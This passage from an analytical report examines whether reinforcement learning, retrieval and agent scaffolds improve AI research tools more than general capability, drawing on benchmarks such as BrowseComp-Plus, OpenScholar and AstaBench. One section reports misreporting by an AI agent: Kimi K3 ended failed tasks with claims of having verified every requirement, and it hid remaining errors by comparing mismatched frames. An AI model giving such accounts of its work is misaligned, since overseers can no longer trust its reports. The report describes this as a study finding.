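On each of planning, science and tool use, one model improved and the other got worse, so whether a skill transfers depends on the model as well as the skill.

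Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, and the change spreads to other questions that look similar to the model. With a single training question, their formula is:

new probability ∝ old probability × (change on the training question)^c

The "change" is the strategy's probability on the training question after training, divided by its probability before training. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal descriptions of the two questions overlap.

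Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on a mathematics problem raises the probability of "calculate" from 50% to 90% and cuts that of "look it up" from 50% to 10%, multiplying them by 1.8 and 0.2. On a literature question with c = 0.5, the model previously looked things up 80% of the time and calculated 20% of the time. Looking up now gets a weight of 0.8 × √0.2 = 0.36, and calculating gets 0.2 × √1.8 = 0.27. After rescaling so that the two add up to 100%, the model looks things up only 57% of the time. If only looking it up works, the mathematics training has made the model worse at literature questions without removing any of its knowledge. If the question needed a calculation, the same change would have helped.

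The Qwen model's written solutions fit this account fairly well. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, but some of these strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new.

Imitation can narrow a model much more. When Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model on worked mathematics solutions instead, its competition score rose to 63.0, but its score for following instructions fell from 66.2 to 22.0. It also scored exactly zero on two other benchmarks, perhaps because it had stopped answering in a form the grader accepted, so the training probably damaged its usefulness more than its underlying ability.

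### What this does to the objection

Critics are right that many of the skills behind research aren't specific to it. Systems that learned to check their work and backtrack on puzzles also did so in mathematics, and practice at finding evidence helped with code. The experiments provide much less evidence about judgement, because nearly all of them reward answers that a program can check.

The premise that whatever improves these skills improves a system generally is less well supported. Search training made one model worse at household tasks and another worse at mathematics. The results better fit a weaker premise, that training helps with tasks that reward the same strategies and can harm tasks that need different ones. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 20 billion weights and trained them on one kind of task. Developers of the largest models train on many kinds of task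 at once, which could spread the benefits more widely. Xi and colleagues found that training in a mix of environments gave better overall results than training in just one.

Developers can repair these losses, so defenders can't rely on them to keep research gains out of general models. Tencent trained four expert models, in mathematics, coding, logic and science. It then continued the search training while also having the search model answer general questions, using the relevant expert's probabilities for each token to train those answers. The final model was competitive at search and better than the original Hunyuan3 on a broad range of general tests. Alibaba's developers also plan to move from specialised agents to general-purpose ones. A developer who wanted a specialist could skip the repair, but a company that sells a general assistant has little reason to.

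## Adding retrieval to a fixed model

DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch improved because their developers changed the weights. Other researchers have kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the documents it reads before answering.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the standard way to combine a retriever with a language model. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Software splits the documents into passages in advance and stores a vector for each one in an index. With BM25, the index instead records which words appear in which passages. When someone asks a question, the retriever ranks the passages by relevance, and the model reads the question and the top few passages before answering.

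Lewis and colleagues describe the result with a sum over the retrieved passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a passage. p_θ(y | x, z) is the probability that the language model, with weights θ, writes y after reading z. p_η(z | x) is the share of influence that the retriever, with parameters η, gives to that passage. According to *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), the software computes each share by raising *e* to the power of the passage's retrieval score, then dividing by the total of these values for all the retrieved passages, so that the shares add up to 1.

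Suppose someone asks how long a certain iron trial lasted, and the right answer is twelve weeks. All the numbers here are invented.

| Passage | Chance that the model answers "twelve weeks" after reading it | Share from old retriever | Share from new retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's own report | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A review that mentions the trial | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A report on a different trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

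With the old retriever, the probability of the right answer is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 49%. With the new retriever, it is about 85%. Both calculations use the same column of values that depend on θ, so the whole improvement comes from η.

In this version of RAG, each passage has to support the entire answer by itself. Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that, as *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains, sums over the passages separately for each token. For example, a two-word answer might draw on two equally weighted passages, one giving the first word a probability of 90% and the second 10%, and the other giving the reverse. The first version gives the full answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The token-by-token version averages the passages before multiplying, which gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

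Later systems mostly dropped the sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes a 2021 method that joins the passages together, as current research tools do, so that the model can read them all at once and compare two trials directly. More important for separability, a company today can attach a retriever to a finished model without changing its weights, whereas Lewis and colleagues trained their language model and the part of the retriever that reads queries.

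### What documents supply

Lewis and colleagues wanted to make a language model's claims traceable to their sources and its knowledge easier to update. Retrieval helps with both. The reader can open the passage behind a claim, and a tool's maker can add this week's papers to the index without training anything. Retrieval also supplies facts too obscure for the model to have learned reliably.

With retrieval, someone still has to come up with a good question, for example by deciding that a doubt about iron supplements calls for a search on side effects in people who aren't anaemic. Retrieval also doesn't settle which evidence to believe. The shares in the formula measure how well a passage matches the question, so a badly run trial on exactly the right topic can get a larger share than a careful trial on a slightly different one. In most tools, telling these trials apart depends on the underlying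 model.

For several years, retrieval seemed to help models recall facts but not reason. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) reported only marginal gains on reasoning tasks and suggested that this was because retrievers look for text that resembles the question. This works for a factual question, because the page with the answer usually shares the question's words or meaning, and the model can copy the fact. But for a puzzle about two trains, the most similar passages may be about trains and not show how to solve the puzzle. Many systems also searched only Wikipedia, which contains few worked solutions.

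With a better collection, ordinary dense retrieval improved scores on benchmarks that include graduate-level science and competition mathematics. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes the collection, which contains 380 billion words from web pages, mathematics, academic papers and educational texts. No single type of source was enough, and educational material, which web collections often lack, consistently helped. *ReasonIR* (2025) instead describes a retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. It added 3.9 points to one small model's score on MMLU, the test of academic and professional subjects, and 7.1 points to another's on the science questions in GPQA.

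Some of these gains may come from recall, since a physics question can be easy for anyone who has the right formula. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared giving models facts, such as definitions and theorems, with giving them procedures, such as solution plans and ways to check an answer. Both helped, but procedures generally helped more. Retrieval can therefore supply some of the planning that critics count as a general skill, if someone has already written the plan down. The model still has to recognise whether the plan fits the problem.

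### The same models with two retrievers

Live web search makes it hard to compare retrievers, because the web keeps changing and search companies don't reveal how they rank pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *BrowseComp-Plus* by using a fixed collection of documents. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find online. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking and supplementing these pages, which left 830 usable questions. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that Google returned for simpler versions of the questions. The final collection has 100,195 documents, and an average of about six per question contain necessary evidence.

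Each model could search as often as it liked and saw the beginnings of five documents per search. Chen and colleagues tested BM25 against Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever. These are the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and GPT-5, which does:

| | BM25 | Dense retriever | Gain from retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
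| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
| Gain from model | 41.3 points | 34.7 points | |

Switching to the better retriever helped both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a lot, but switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 helped more than twice as much. GPT-5 with the weaker retriever beat GPT-4.1 with the stronger one by more than 20 points.

Changing both the retriever and the model added 55.5 points. If the gains were independent, the total would have been 62.1, with 20.8 from the retriever and 41.3 from the model. The overlap of 6.6 points probably arises because a model that searches well can find some of the same documents with a poor retriever. Averaging each part's gain over both settings of the other part is a reasonable way to divide the credit, and it gives 17.5 points to the retriever and 38 to the model.

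Whether retrievers matter less as models improve depends on the measure. Measured by the share of failures removed, the dense retriever helped GPT-5 (32%) more than GPT-4.1 (24%). A weak model may also gain very little. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose only from 3.5% to 10.4%, mostly because it averaged fewer than one search per question, even though it was instructed to use the search tool.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models without the need to search, by giving them all the documents with relevant evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, a gap of about 10 points, compared with 25 when they used the dense retriever. Most of the difference between the two models on this benchmark therefore comes from finding documents rather than understanding them. No real retriever could match this selection of documents, however, because the people and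 the model that collected the evidence already knew the answers.

The choice of search terms also makes a large difference. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. With the same retriever, GPT-5 found 61.7% of them by writing its own queries and trying again when they failed. The model's decisions about what to search for helped far more than a better ranking of the first results.

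### Word matching with a stronger searcher

BM25 had a disadvantage in these tests, because its settings suited short passages and the documents averaged more than 5,000 words. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, corrected this. For each word in a query, BM25 adds the following to a document's score:

rarity × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is how many times the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The setting b determines how much the formula penalises long documents, and k₁ determines how quickly further mentions of a word stop adding to the score. In a document of average length, with the usual k₁ of 0.9, ten mentions count 1.7 times as much as one. Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ to 25, which makes ten mentions count 7.4 times as much. This makes sense for long documents, where a single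 mention may be incidental but ten probably aren't. They also raised b from 0.4 to 1.

The Pi-Serini agent gives the model three tools. One runs a search and saves up to 1,000 results, showing the model the first five. Another shows results further down the saved list. The third opens a document a section at a time, so the model can search deeply without filling its limited input with text it doesn't need.

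| Model | Retriever and agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25, original agent | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | Dense retriever, original agent | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | Tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tuned BM25, Pi-Serini | 83.1% |

Hsu and colleagues had a different model grade the same answers, so their scores for the original agent are a little higher than Chen and colleagues'.

GPT-5 gained 16.3 points with no change to its weights and no neural retriever. The cost of running the whole benchmark also fell from about $400 to $95. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, changing only the two BM25 settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Part of this gain may not carry over to other collections, because Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using 100 questions from the same benchmark.

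These results suggest that a model that can search well has much less need for a specialised retriever. The model can make up for a crude ranking by trying different words, looking further down the list and opening promising documents. The results show that word matching can be good enough to compete, but Hsu and colleagues didn't run Pi-Serini with the dense retriever, so we don't know whether a better retriever would have raised the scores further.

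The larger problem now seems to be how the model uses its search results. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the saved lists contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. Longer lists didn't solve this. With GPT-5.4, the share of evidence in the lists rose from 70.5% to 95.8% as the lists grew from 5 to 1,000 results, but the share the model looked at never exceeded 75%.

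Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, is an even clearer example. Its searches found 94.1% of the evidence, almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but it answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%. When it lost to GPT-5.5, it often kept pursuing a weak candidate after the clues had stopped fitting, while GPT-5.5 returned to the original question. No retriever provided the judgement to do this, which is the kind of judgement critics have in mind.

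### When a specialised retriever does worse

Word matching beat two specialised retrievers at finding scientific papers in SAGE, a benchmark that asks agents to identify papers from clues. Hu and colleagues replaced DR Tulu's web search with a fixed collection of papers and tested all three retrievers on it. The two specialised retrievers were built from language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each search returned five papers.

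| Retriever | Correct paper found | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8% | 25.5 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 46.9% | 26.0 |
| ReasonIR | 38.7% | 17.3 |

The open-ended questions ask for background reading on a topic and have several right answers, so exact words matter less there.

Hu and colleagues attribute the large gap on the other questions mainly to DR Tulu's keyword-style searches, since the dense retrievers were trained on natural sentences. In one case, ReasonIR kept returning papers with "physics-informed" in their titles, which led DR Tulu to search further in the same direction. But keywords can't be the whole explanation, because SearchR1-32B, another search agent, writes its queries as ordinary sentences and also found about twice as many papers with BM25 as with gte-Qwen2-7B.

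Document length probably matters too. The papers in SAGE are about twice as long as the pages in BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer usually appears near the beginning. A dense retriever compresses a whole paper into one vector and can easily lose a detail from a table late in the paper. The best retriever depends on the documents and on how the model phrases its searches, so a retriever's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its value in a particular tool.

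In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever and let Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 search a folder of the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary command-line tools, such as grep, which finds every line containing a given piece of text. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 69% for the same model with the dense retriever, and the cost was 29% lower. The comparison slightly favors the command-line version, because it ran inside Claude Code, a sophisticated commercial scaffold, while the retriever version used a simpler agent.

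The command-line version got 176 questions right that the other version got wrong. For 59 of these, the retriever had already found every document that contained the answer, and for another 83 it had found some of them. So most of the improvement came from what the model did after it reached a useful document, such as searching it for an exact name and following that name into another file.

This approach doesn't work well with large collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and the model needed more than twice as many tool calls. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was only 37.5%. Accuracy falls much less with a dense retriever. When Chen and colleagues expanded their collection to almost 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the dense retriever fell only from 10.4% to 7.1%, though it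 was too low to start with to fall by much. Tools that search tens of millions of papers still need an index.

### OpenScholar

Questions with one short answer are easy to grade but leave out most of what a literature review involves. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for longer questions that require several papers. It searches 45 million open-access papers, divided into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words. A small retriever selects 100 passages, and the tool adds results from Semantic Scholar and web search. Then a *reranker*, a slower network that reads the question and a passage together, chooses the ten best.

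The underlying model writes a draft from these ten passages, then writes up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment identifies a gap, the tool searches again. The model revises the draft after each comment, then checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

Asai and colleagues tested this process with GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, and with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They also trained the smaller Llama model further on questions and answers that a larger one had produced with the same process. The table shows scores on 100 computer science questions.

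| Underlying model | Alone | With retrieved passages | With the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 (after further training) |

Basic retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by 7.4 points, and reranking, comments and citation checks added another 5.3. The trained 8-billion-weight model with retrieval beat GPT-4o without it, so on these questions retrieval more than made up for a weaker model. Most of the smaller model's improvement didn't depend on its training. In a test of the separate parts, the full process scored 51.3 with the trained model and 49.4 with the ordinary one.

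The scores probably exaggerate how much the substance improved. Experts wrote a list of points that a good answer should contain, and this list determines 60% of the score. The other 40% covers general qualities, including citations and excerpts, which a tool with retrieved passages can provide much more easily than a model working from memory.

Citations improved the most. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented 79% of the computer science papers it cited and 95% of the biomedical ones. Asai and colleagues found no invented papers in the answers from their 8-billion-weight model. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. The model scored 48 out of 100 in computer science on a measure of whether claims had adequate and relevant citations. The measure is somewhat strict because it ignores citations in neighbouring sentences.

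The smaller Llama model also had trouble using the passages it was given. Before its extra training, its answers improved when the number of passages rose from five to ten, but got worse with more than ten. A larger library is therefore of limited use if the model can't keep track of the passages retrieved from it.

Asai and colleagues then asked 16 scientists to compare the tool's answers with answers by other experts, who had spent nearly an hour on each of 108 questions and weren't allowed to use language models. No one judged answers to their own questions.

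| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tied | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar with its own model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

With OpenScholar, GPT-4o went from usually losing to experts to usually beating them, with no change to its weights. The scientists mainly liked how much ground the answers covered. Length explains little of the result, although OpenScholar's answers with GPT-4o were 2.4 times as long as the human ones. When Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to roughly human length, the scientists still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full versions.

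The human answers were a modest standard, however, because an expert with a week to spend would have covered more. The judges also noted that OpenScholar sometimes chose outdated or less representative papers. Recognising which papers a field regards as important takes judgement that similarity scores don't capture. OpenScholar approximates this judgement by giving more weight to papers with many citations, which doesn't help it identify good papers that are too new to have been cited much.

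OpenScholar also influenced DR Tulu, a model with new weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, explained in *Now in Nature* (2026) that DR Tulu continues this work.

### Whether the model has become more capable

These experiments confirm the parts claim. GPT-5 had the same weights with both retrievers, and it did better with one of them because of the documents it could consult. Retrieval improves the system as a whole on almost any task that needs documents. Exceptions include a set of detailed questions about individual AI papers, where GPT-4o's answers matched the reference answers slightly less well with retrieval than without.

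How far the gains spread beyond research depends on the document collection. A library of medical trials is little help to someone drafting a contract, but the broad collections described earlier raised scores on MMLU and GPQA, which people use to measure general capability. Retrieval from a specialised collection should therefore have a higher differential ratio than retrieval from a broad one. None of these experiments tested one system on both research and unrelated tasks, so the ratio can't be calculated from them. Retrieval methods also transfer to other fields more easily than the documents do. A company could use OpenScholar's reranking process on court judgments without using OpenScholar's papers.

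Critics can point out that strong retrievers come from general language models. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) reports that even the original RAG system of 2020 used a version of BERT, Google's early language model, to turn documents into vectors. Qwen3-Embedding comes from Alibaba's general Qwen3 models, and its larger versions retrieve better. The top five results from the version with 0.6 billion weights contained 6.2% of the evidence documents in BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 14.5% for the version with 8 billion.

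General models also contribute less obviously, by helping to build retrieval systems, so some of the gains from better retrieval come from earlier progress in general AI. OpenScholar's reranker has only 340 million parameters, but it learned from relevance ratings by a Llama model with 70 billion. Removing the reranker lowered the GPT-4o version's score from 57.7 to 52.4. In SAGE, Hu and colleagues had a large Qwen model read every paper and choose eight keywords for it, which they added to the text along with details such as authors and venue. This raised the share of papers that DR Tulu found with BM25 from 75.8% to 84%.

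This weakens any claim that retrieval is a separate technology with its own rate of progress. It matters less to people who worry about the pace of AI, because turning an existing model into a retriever doesn't make the next general model better. Retrieval can also improve without language models. For example, changing two settings in BM25, which dates from 1994, raised GPT-5.4's score by 18 points.

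However, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may be harder to train as a search agent when its retriever finds few useful documents. If so, better retrievers would make it easier to use reinforcement learning to teach models to search, and the resulting skill would be in the models' weights.

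## Adding workflow software to a fixed model

Retrieval accounted for only part of OpenScholar's improvement. Its scaffold organised the reranking, written comments and citation checks that produced the rest. Other scaffolds do much more, such as passing parts of a job to separate agents, rerunning code that crashed, or stopping a model that keeps making the same mistake.

### A loop and a pipeline

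Suppose a doctor asks for a table of iron trials in women who are tired but not anaemic, with each trial's dose, length and result. The simplest scaffold in common use is *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting". It gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as a paper search. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes its final answer. The model therefore decides which searches to run, in what order, and when it has enough trials.

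In a specialised pipeline, a programmer makes many of these choices in advance. One component might detect that the doctor wants a table and send the request to a sub-agent built to make tables. The sub-agent's code could then go through the trials one at a time, find the passage that gives the dose and fill in the cell, calling the model only to read the passage. The programmer has then done most of the planning once for every table that anyone requests.

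Even a simple loop has to determine what information the model receives when something goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this decided the outcome. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image. It wrote a script for an image editor but left out the command to quit, so the editor kept waiting for input. In a scaffold called Pi, which sets no time limit on commands, the model received nothing further, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no image. When Kimi K3 made the same mistake in another scaffold, openJiuwen, the software stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the missing command, found that the editor had already saved the image, and passed the test. It was lucky that the image had been saved, but the model could not have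 checked for it without the timeout message.

### AstaBench

Comparisons of research tools often fail to separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the documents. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tries to control for this with more than 2,400 problems in 11 benchmarks, covering literature research, writing and running code, data analysis, and whole research projects. Each problem comes with standard tools. Most of the literature problems have a paper search that hides anything published after a cut-off date, and problems in the other three categories have a notebook for running code. *AstaBench* also records what each agent spent, using a fixed price list, because an agent can often raise its score by answering many times and taking a majority vote.

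They tested 57 agents. The best was Ai2's own Asta v0, a specialised system that scored 53.0%. ReAct with GPT-5 came next with 44.0%.

The nine-point lead doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold on a fixed model. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), the post that launched the benchmark, explains that Asta v0 sends each problem to one of five helper agents, which together use five models, all older than GPT-5. Asta v0 also used its own tools instead of the standard ones. Careful engineering allowed older models to beat a newer one running in a plain loop, but the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from the workflow rather than from the tools or the choice of a suitable model for each task. The engineering was also expensive, and Asta v0 cost more to run on whole research projects.

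Specialised software helped most with finding papers. In the original results, Ai2's Paper Finder scored more than twice as high as ReAct on one of the two search benchmarks. In October 2025, Ai2 changed the instructions for the search tasks to match the scoring more fairly, which raised the general agents' scores on that benchmark. Paper Finder's score stayed the same because it already replaced that part of the instructions with its own. Paper Finder was still well ahead, but some of its original lead came from the poor instructions given to the other agents.

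The advantage was smaller on long literature questions. Three specialised tools, including Elicit, scored about 85% or higher, mainly because their citations were better. The other commercial research tools did no better than the best ReAct agent, which had only a good model and a paper search.

Bragg and colleagues also put GPT-5 into scaffolds previously used with older models. Three of Ai2's specialised agents performed worse with GPT-5, including those for literature questions and data analysis. In ReAct, switching from OpenAI's earlier o3 to GPT-5 raised scores by 5 points or less on most benchmarks, but by 13 on literature questions and 25 on running experiments from published machine-learning papers. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, leaving it less adaptable to other workflows. If this continues, they write, "there may be diminishing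 value in application-specific workflows".

Another explanation is that programmers write a specialised agent's prompts while watching how current models behave, so the prompts may correct habits that the next model doesn't have. On either explanation, a workflow that helps one model can limit its successor's performance. This doesn't always happen, though, as Ai2's agent for making literature tables did best with GPT-5.

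### The plain loop catches up

In April 2026, Ai2 tested newer models in ReAct and published the results in Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026).

| Agent | Overall score |
|---|---|
| ReAct with Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.0% |
| ReAct with Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.3% |
| ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% |
| Asta v0 (2025) | 53.0% |
| ReAct with GPT-5.5 | 52.9% |
| ReAct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% |
| ReAct with GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

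Within eight months, Asta v0 had gone from nine points ahead of the best plain loop to five points behind it. Better models explain only part of this, because Ai2 ran its general agents at medium reasoning effort in 2025 but used the highest settings for the Claude and GPT models in 2026. This sharply raised costs, to an average of $3.54 per problem for Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.61 for GPT-5.5.

Ai2 also had to replace two of the models that grade answers, because their developers had withdrawn them. The new grader for whole research projects is stricter about invented results and placeholder code. Ai2 re-scored the older runs to keep the comparison fair, but still reports 53.0% for Asta v0. That grader is a Claude model, and whole projects are the only category in which Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5. If the grader is biased towards Claude, Opus 4.7's lead over Asta v0 is overstated. GPT-5.5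 would not benefit from that bias and still matched Asta v0, so it is safer to conclude that plain loops caught up than that they moved five points ahead.

The update does not include a version of Asta v0 rebuilt around the new models. Such a version might score higher than any of these agents, so specialised workflows may still help. But the results show that a developer can match a year-old workflow by waiting for better models and doing almost no engineering.

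### Ten steps in a row

In AstaBench's hardest problems, an agent starts from a research idea and has to design the experiment, program it, run it and write up the results. Agents completed up to about 70% of the steps in these projects but hardly ever finished a whole one. Bragg and colleagues explain this with the formula *pⁿ*, the probability of completing a project whose *n* steps each succeed independently with probability *p*. With ten steps and a 70% chance of success at each, the probability is about 3%.

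| Success rate per step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steps in a real project aren't independent. If agents did everything right in 70% of projects and everything wrong in the rest, they would also complete 70% of steps but would finish 70% of projects. The highest completion rate Bragg and colleagues measured was 5%, which is close to the formula's prediction. Failures therefore seem to be spread across nearly all projects rather than concentrated in a few impossible ones.

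This arithmetic gives scaffolds a lot of room to help, because a small improvement at each step multiplies. Suppose a scaffold checks every step, catches a share *c* of the failures, and lets the model try once more. The success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If *p* is 70% and *c* is 50%, an invented figure, each step succeeds 80.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 3% to 11%. Raising the model's own success rate from 70% to 80% would have almost the same effect.

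Failures are hard to catch. Software can easily detect a crash or a missing file, and in the runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined closely, models usually fixed a problem once the scaffold had returned a usable error. Mistakes that produce no error are much harder to detect. Li, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. The model ended 35 of them with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the model had verified every requirement.

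One of these tasks was to build a simulated games console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi K3 had no copy of the reference, so it wrote its own simulation of the console to compare against. It made real repairs, but the last differences disappeared only because it compared frame 60 of one with frame 40 of the other. openJiuwen prompts the model to re-check its work before finishing, and Kimi K3 repeated the same faulty comparison. The official test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. A scaffold can make a model check its work, but the check will miss errors that the model doesn't recognise as mistakes. The filter for randomised trials in the caffeine review would pass this kind of check too.

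### The same model in different scaffolds

Several studies from 2026 held the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. The effects were large in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) and in a study by Li, Zhou and colleagues. They were smaller in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev), *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues) and *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues). The last column shows the difference between a model's results with its best and worst scaffolds.

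| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 100 programming tasks | 8.5 to 13.0 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 5 models, 4 shared scaffolds | 63 hard command-line tasks | 6 to 27 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 642 programming tasks | 0.9 to 7.5 |
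| Li, Yang and colleagues | 3 models, up to 3 scaffolds | 36 AI research and development tasks | 3.5 at most (best of three runs) |

Most of these tasks involve programming, where automatic tests make grading easy. A scaffold might matter more or less in a literature review, where misreading a trial produces no error message.

Weak baselines explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues wrote three scaffolds of increasing sophistication. The simplest deliberately had no retries, no checking and no way to compress a long history. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% with the simplest scaffold and 65.5% with the most sophisticated, while GPT-5.4 scored 55.0% and 63.5%. Without the simplest scaffold, the gains fall to between 1.5 and 9 points, similar to those in the studies that found small effects.

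Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. In their data, changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. But they chose three models with very similar scores on a public leaderboard, so a small difference was likely. They limit their claim to models of comparable strength, so it doesn't cover how better scaffolds compare with a new generation of models.

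*Task difficulty* also matters. Dan and colleagues' benchmark was nearly too easy for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which solved about 96% to 98% of it in every scaffold. Inkling ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a difference of 22 percentage points. Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45 of the same tasks, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 to 44. An average over mostly easy tasks can therefore hide a large effect on the hard ones, though 51 tasks is a small sample.

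Some tasks also provide their own feedback. In Li, Yang and colleagues' study, the agents had between 2 and 12 hours to improve a program or a model, and an automatic test scored their work as they went. An agent that made a bad change could see its score fall and undo the change. The best of three runs scored about the same in every scaffold, but the average varied more. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 5.5 points more in its developer's scaffold than in Anthropic's Claude Code. In this setting, a good scaffold mainly made success more reliable.

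The largest differences came from scaffolds that suited one model and not another. On the hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.1% in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in Pi. GPT-6 Astra did well in Pi partly because it set its own time limits on most of its commands, so Pi's lack of a default limit did it little harm. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 repeatedly left out a required part of an editing command. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only one run per task, so small differences could be luck, but Claude Opus 5's 27-point gap represents 17 of the 63 tasks.

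### Differences in cost

Scaffolds can affect how many tokens a model uses much more than how many tasks it solves. Vats and Golev found that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but for each task solved, it used about 28,000 tokens in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, 41 times as many. The ratio was similar for the other model they tested.

The true ratio is probably smaller. Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally resends its growing history each time. Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own token count and acknowledge that differences in counting may explain part of the gap. Other studies found differences of two to four times. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in another scaffold. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-6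 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in a scaffold from DeepSeek, and it scored 8 points higher in Pi.

A research tool that costs a quarter as much can check four times as many papers for the same money. A comparison of accuracy alone would not show this improvement in research assistance.

### Whether weaker models depend more on the scaffold

A weak model makes more mistakes for a scaffold to catch, so a good scaffold should help it more. In support of this, *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran each model in seven scaffolds and found that stronger models' average scores varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between strength and variation. The best model, OpenAI's GPT Sol, averaged almost the same score in every scaffold, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9 points. A strong model may therefore still need the right scaffold to complete a task fully.

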